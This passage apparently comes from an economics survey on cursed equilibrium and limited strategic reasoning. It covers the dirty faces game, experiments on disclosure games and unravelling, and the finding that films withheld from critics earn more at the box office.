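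In the dirty faces game, a level-1 player thinks her partner's choice to wait was random, so she learns nothing from it. She never claims when she sees a dirty face, just like a fully cursed CSE player. A level-2 player knows that her partner may be level 0 or level 1, and that only a level-0 partner would have waited after seeing that her face was clean. Lin estimates that people in the two-player game think 1.27 steps ahead on average, which implies that a level-2 player initially believes there is a 44 per cent chance that her partner is level 0. After he waits, she lowers the chance that her own face is clean from 33 to about 12 per cent, which is low enough for her to claim.

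The model fitted the data much better than a version in which players commit to a complete plan at the start. It fitted about as well as quantal response equilibrium adapted to games in stages, which assumes random errors but not limited reasoning. For the three-player game, the estimated average fell to 0.37 steps of reasoning. A person's level therefore seems to depend on how hard the game is, which makes it less useful for predicting what they will do in other games.

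Lin did not fit CSE to the data, and the two-player game could hardly distinguish it from limited reasoning because each player has only one chance to learn from the other's waiting. Under CSE, a player who claims at that point has a χ of 0.6 or less. Under the hierarchy model, most such players are at level 2 or above. Either theory can match the 62 per cent with a suitable mixture of players. CSE also needs random error to explain the hasty claims, which under the hierarchy model come from level 0 players.

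A longer game would give players more evidence, but both theories predict that players grow more confident that their own face is dirty with each period of waiting. In CSE, the believed chance of a clean face is χ/3 after one wait and χ²/3 after two, so a player with χ = 0.75 would wait in the second period and claim in the third. A level-2 player becomes more confident because a partner who keeps waiting is less and less likely to be choosing at random.

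CSE is also hard to refute in a longer game because it allows several outcomes. With five periods and the same payoffs, two players whose χ is between about 0.51 and 0.6 could both claim in the second, third or fourth period. One more round of evidence is useful to a player only if her partner waits too, so the players have to coordinate on how long to wait.

A better test is to change what players know about their partner. If people fail to claim because they think their partner may choose at random, they should do better when they know their partner reasons perfectly. Lin cites a 2015 experiment by Sascha Grehl and Andreas Tutić in which people played with fully rational robots and still failed. This is evidence against doubt about the partner being the main cause. Cursedness in Eyster and Rabin's sense could explain the result, but so could difficulty in reasoning through the steps. Other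 studies that Lin cites found that failures were related to cognitive ability. Choo and Zhou reported in 2022 that departures from equilibrium fell significantly when a market mechanism selected who took part.

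## Silence as information: disclosure experiments and films withheld from critics

In the dirty faces game, a player who waits gives away information without meaning to. Silence can also hide something, as when a restaurant doesn't display its hygiene grade. Economists study this with disclosure games, in which the sender can reveal his information or say nothing but cannot lie.

Suppose the sender has a number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The receiver guesses the number and earns more the closer she gets, while the sender earns more the higher she guesses. Showing the number costs nothing.

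- If silence told the receiver nothing, she would guess 3, the average. Senders with a 4 or 5 do better to show their numbers.
- Silence then comes only from senders with a 1, 2 or 3, whose average is 2, so a sender with a 3 does better to show it.
- That leaves the 1s and 2s, who average 1.5, so a sender with a 2 shows it too.
- Only the 1s are left, and the receiver should guess 1 whenever she sees nothing.

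Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published this argument in 1981, and economists call the process unravelling.

A fully cursed receiver guesses 3 after any silence, so senders with a 1 or 2 gain by hiding it. Partial cursedness may do no harm. If the receiver follows the CSE rule and only 1s stay silent, her estimate after silence is χ × 3 + (1 − χ) × 1, or 1 + 2χ. A sender with a 2 then does better to show it if χ is below ½. But if 1s and 2s both hide, her estimate is 1.5 + 1.5χ, and a sender with a 2 has no reason to show it when χ is above ⅓. If χ is 0.4, either pattern could persist. A full SCE receiver interprets silence correctly because she has observed it.

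### What receivers guess when they see nothing

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, found that senders showed good numbers and withheld bad ones, and that many receivers were not sceptical enough about the withheld numbers. Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw*, built on this design. They compared the game in which the sender has one of five possible numbers with a game in which the sender has two such numbers and can show both, one or neither.

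| | One number | Two numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of 1s and 2s that senders showed | 16.5% | 33.4% |
| Share of all numbers that senders showed | 57.2% | 65% |
| Receivers' average guess for a hidden number | Close to 3 | Close to 3 |

Since the numbers were equally likely, these rates imply that senders showed about 85 per cent of the 3s, 4s and 5s, and that the hidden numbers averaged about 2 in both games. Receivers guessed almost as if silence gave no information about the number.

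Farina and Leccese expected a second number to make receivers more sceptical of blanks. A receiver who sees a 4 next to a blank has a strong hint that the blank is bad, and in theory should conclude that it is a 1. Senders also expected more scepticism, and they showed twice as many of their low numbers. But receivers became no more sceptical. In this case the senders' belief was wrong, and those who showed a 1 or 2 usually lost by it.

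### Wrong beliefs or unused ones

A receiver who guesses 3 after silence may think that senders hide high and low numbers alike, or she may know that they hide the low ones but fail to use this when she guesses. To tell these apart, Jin and colleagues asked participants for their beliefs as well as their choices. Guesses followed stated beliefs closely, and many people's beliefs were too optimistic. Receivers who had correct beliefs but didn't use them would have stated sceptical beliefs and still guessed too high. Senders' beliefs about receivers were accurate on average, and the senders who expected higher guesses withheld more.

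Receivers' stated beliefs point to wrong beliefs about other people more directly than most of the evidence from auctions and takeovers does. Receivers have already seen the silence, so failed contingent reasoning is a less likely explanation. However, a receiver who guessed 3 without much thought may then state a belief that justifies the guess.

Farina and Leccese instead asked receivers how likely each hidden number was and paid them for accuracy. This avoids assuming that people apply Bayes' rule correctly to what they believe about senders. The answers confirm that receivers overestimated the hidden numbers, but they can't show why, because a receiver who misjudges senders and one who judges them correctly but draws the wrong conclusion would give the same answer.

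Senders' mistakes can also keep disclosure incomplete. Farina and Leccese describe a 2015 experiment by Benndorf, Kübler and Normann in which a computer played the receiver. Unravelling was still incomplete, though naive receivers could not be the cause. Some senders evidently don't reason far enough to see that hiding information will hurt them.

A high guess after silence can be rational if some senders have nothing to show. Suppose half of them have no proof of their number. If those with proof hide only 1s and 2s, the silent senders' numbers average about 2.6, so a rational receiver should guess well above 1 and a sender with a 2 is right to hide it. Two earlier experiments, by Dickhaut and colleagues and by King and Wallin, included senders who might have no information, and their results broadly agreed with the theory. In the five-number game every sender has a number to show, so receivers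 don't have this reason to guess high, but people outside the laboratory often do.

### Learning what silence hides

Receivers do learn if they keep finding out what senders were hiding. Farina and Leccese report that departures from equilibrium tended to disappear as people learned in a version of Jin and colleagues' experiment with feedback after each round, and that the same happened in two older experiments, by Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey in 1989 and by King and Wallin in 1991.

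Feedback helped buyers in the takeover game much less, probably because their results were harder to interpret. In the disclosure game, if only 1s and 2s stay silent, a receiver who guesses 3 is too high every time. She can see that hidden numbers are low and lower her guess without thinking about the sender's motives. Senders with a 2 then find that they do better by showing it, which leaves only the 1s silent. Unravelling can therefore happen by adjustment alone, without anyone working through the whole argument.

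Requiring senders to report does not entirely solve the problem. In *Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018), senders had to report truthfully but could choose how complicated to make the report. They chose a complicated one more than half the time. This benefited senders, since receivers made systematic mistakes in reading such reports, possibly because they didn't ask why a sender would make a simple fact hard to find.

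### Films that open without reviews

Film studios usually show a new film to critics before its release, so that reviews appear by opening day. When they don't, the industry calls it a cold opening. The studio's choice is close to the disclosure game. According to an earlier draft of *To Review or Not to Review*, the median film in its sample cost $35 million to make, while a screening for critics costs thousands of dollars. Test audiences also give studios a good idea of a film's quality. If moviegoers were fully rational, studios should withhold only the very worst films.

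The published version, *To Review or Not to Review* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2012), uses 1,303 films that opened widely in the United States between 2000 and 2009. Films that opened cold, without being shown to critics first, earned 10 to 30 per cent more at the domestic box office than films of similar quality, after controlling for factors such as budget, genre and stars. Studios withheld about 11 per cent of the 1,414 films in the full data set. *Let Critics See the Movie in Advance* (Conversable Economist, 2012), a summary of the study, reports that these films had an average critics' score of 30 out of 100, compared with 47 for all films.

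Several other patterns fit the idea that these films fooled some of their audience:

- People who rated films on the website IMDb gave cold-opened films about half a point less, out of ten, than reviewed films of comparable quality. This is what you would expect if some of them had gone expecting something better.
- In the earlier draft, which covers films up to mid-2006, the extra revenue disappeared in Britain, in Mexico and in video rentals, where people could usually read American reviews first. Over the full ten years it was weaker abroad, particularly in Mexico.
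- The extra revenue also appears when fans' ratings replace critics' ratings as the measure of quality. Critics who marked films down out of annoyance at not seeing them early would therefore not explain it.

### Studios that learned and audiences that did not

Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2013), in *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field*, fitted two models to studios' choices and opening-weekend revenue. In the equilibrium model, moviegoers assume that an unreviewed film is as bad as possible, and studios withhold films from critics only by random error. In the cognitive hierarchy model, a moviegoer who takes no steps of reasoning expects an unreviewed film to be average, at the 50th percentile. One who takes a single step realises that studios would then withhold every film below the 50th percentile, so she expects the 25th, and further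 steps lower her estimate again.

| | 2000–2005 | 2006–2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of films opened cold | 6% | 18% |
| Average quality of those films (percentile) | 13 | 24 |
| Extra opening-weekend revenue, from the data | 5.9% | 30.1% |
| Extra revenue predicted by the equilibrium model | −10.1% | −7.5% |
| Extra revenue predicted by the cognitive hierarchy model | 10.5% | 17.7% |
| Quality that moviegoers expected, cognitive hierarchy model | 25 | 50 |
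| Moviegoers' average steps of reasoning | 1.6 | 0 |
| Studios' average steps of reasoning | 100 | 5 |

The equilibrium model gets the sign of the extra revenue wrong. The cognitive hierarchy model gets it right but fits the data as a whole only slightly better, since few films opened cold. Some of its estimates are very imprecise. The estimate of 1.6 steps for moviegoers in the first period has a standard error of almost 10, and the extra revenue in that period is too small to distinguish from zero. The estimate of 100 steps for studios is the highest value the model allowed.

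The film data can't distinguish limited reasoning from cursedness, because a moviegoer who takes no steps of reasoning and a fully cursed one both expect an unreviewed film to be average. The earlier draft did fit cursed equilibrium and estimated a χ of 0.92 for moviegoers, close to the 0.8 that Eyster and Rabin had estimated from the experiment by Forsythe and colleagues. But in the 2013 estimate for 2000–2005, nearly the same years, moviegoers expected 25 when the films' true average was 13, which corresponds to a χ of about 0.3. Because the estimate varies this much with the method and the sample, it is weak evidence of how cursed audiences are.

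Studios' choices fit neither number. If audiences think unreviewed films are average, a studio gains by withholding every film that is below average, or about half of them. Studios withheld so few that the earlier draft's best-fitting χ was zero when the model had to account for their choices too. Brown and colleagues think studios overestimated their audiences at first and then learned, as cold openings became more common. Studios may also have had reasons not to withhold films that the model leaves out, such as their reputation.

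Audiences showed no sign of learning. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that moviegoers became more naive as cold openings tripled, which would be odd. Brown and colleagues speculate that new moviegoers keep replacing those who have learned, since people aged 12 to 24 buy a third of tickets. Newcomers may sustain the winner's curse among bidders in the same way. Alternatively, studios may have got better at choosing which films to withhold, which would have increased the extra revenue even if audiences had not changed.

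### What box-office figures cannot settle

Studios chose which films to open cold, so the films weren't randomly assigned. No cold-opened film scored above 67 with critics, so the data can't show what withholding a good film would do. Brown and colleagues tried to correct for the studios' choices by matching each cold-opened film with reviewed films whose other characteristics made them about equally likely to open cold. The estimated gain from opening cold rose to between 35 and 55 per cent. But matching corrects only for characteristics the researchers measured, and the gain disappeared when they matched only films from 2000–2005.

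Brown and colleagues could not measure how good a film's trailer was. An unusually good trailer might make an awful film look attractive, which would give the studio good reason to keep critics away. They argue against this explanation because a studio with such a trailer should spend heavily on marketing, yet cold-opened films with expensive marketing did worse than those with cheap marketing. But marketing spending doesn't show how misleading a trailer was. The low fan ratings don't rule out the explanation either, since a misleading trailer would also disappoint fans. The weaker effect abroad is harder to explain this way, unless foreign audiences saw different advertising.

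The more serious difficulty is that many people may not know that a film opened cold. A moviegoer who never noticed the studio's decision isn't cursed just because she draws no conclusion from it. Suppose she misses half of all reviews and can't tell a missed review from one that doesn't exist. If studios withhold 11 per cent of films, then a film whose review she hasn't seen has only about a one in five chance of having opened cold. A fully rational moviegoer would expect such a film to rank at about 47 out of 100, barely below average.

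The earlier draft of *To Review or Not to Review* gives two arguments against the explanation that moviegoers miss reviews. People who miss reviews should be as disappointed by bad films that critics reviewed before release as by bad films withheld from critics, but they were more disappointed by the withheld films. They should also be pleasantly surprised by good films, which would make fans' ratings rise faster than critics' ratings, but this didn't happen.

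The first argument assumes that everyone who looks for a review can tell when there is none. If they can't, a bad film with reviews loses the people who read them, but a bad film that opens cold misleads everyone. Cold openings would then bring in more money and more disappointed fans without anyone reasoning badly. The second argument is stronger. A direct test would be to tell randomly chosen people that critics had not seen a film and measure their interest in going. The news would lower interest among rational people who had failed to notice, but not among fully cursed people.

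### Silence in other markets

Farina and Leccese cite field studies in which firms withheld nutrition labels, restaurants withheld hygiene grades and managers withheld information from investors. These studies show that unravelling is often incomplete, but some silence is consistent with full rationality, because disclosure may be expensive or customers may be unsure whether the firm has anything to disclose. To find evidence of cursedness, a researcher also has to measure what customers concluded from the silence, as the film study tried to do with fans' ratings.

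Farina and Leccese report that Bourveau, Breuer and Stoumbos found that learning increased disclosure among American streetcar companies in the 1890s. In Hollywood, disclosure seems to have fallen instead. Learning could explain both trends, depending on who learns. Companies have a reason to disclose once investors have learned to distrust silence, whereas studios have a reason to stop showing films to critics once they learn how little audiences infer from silence.
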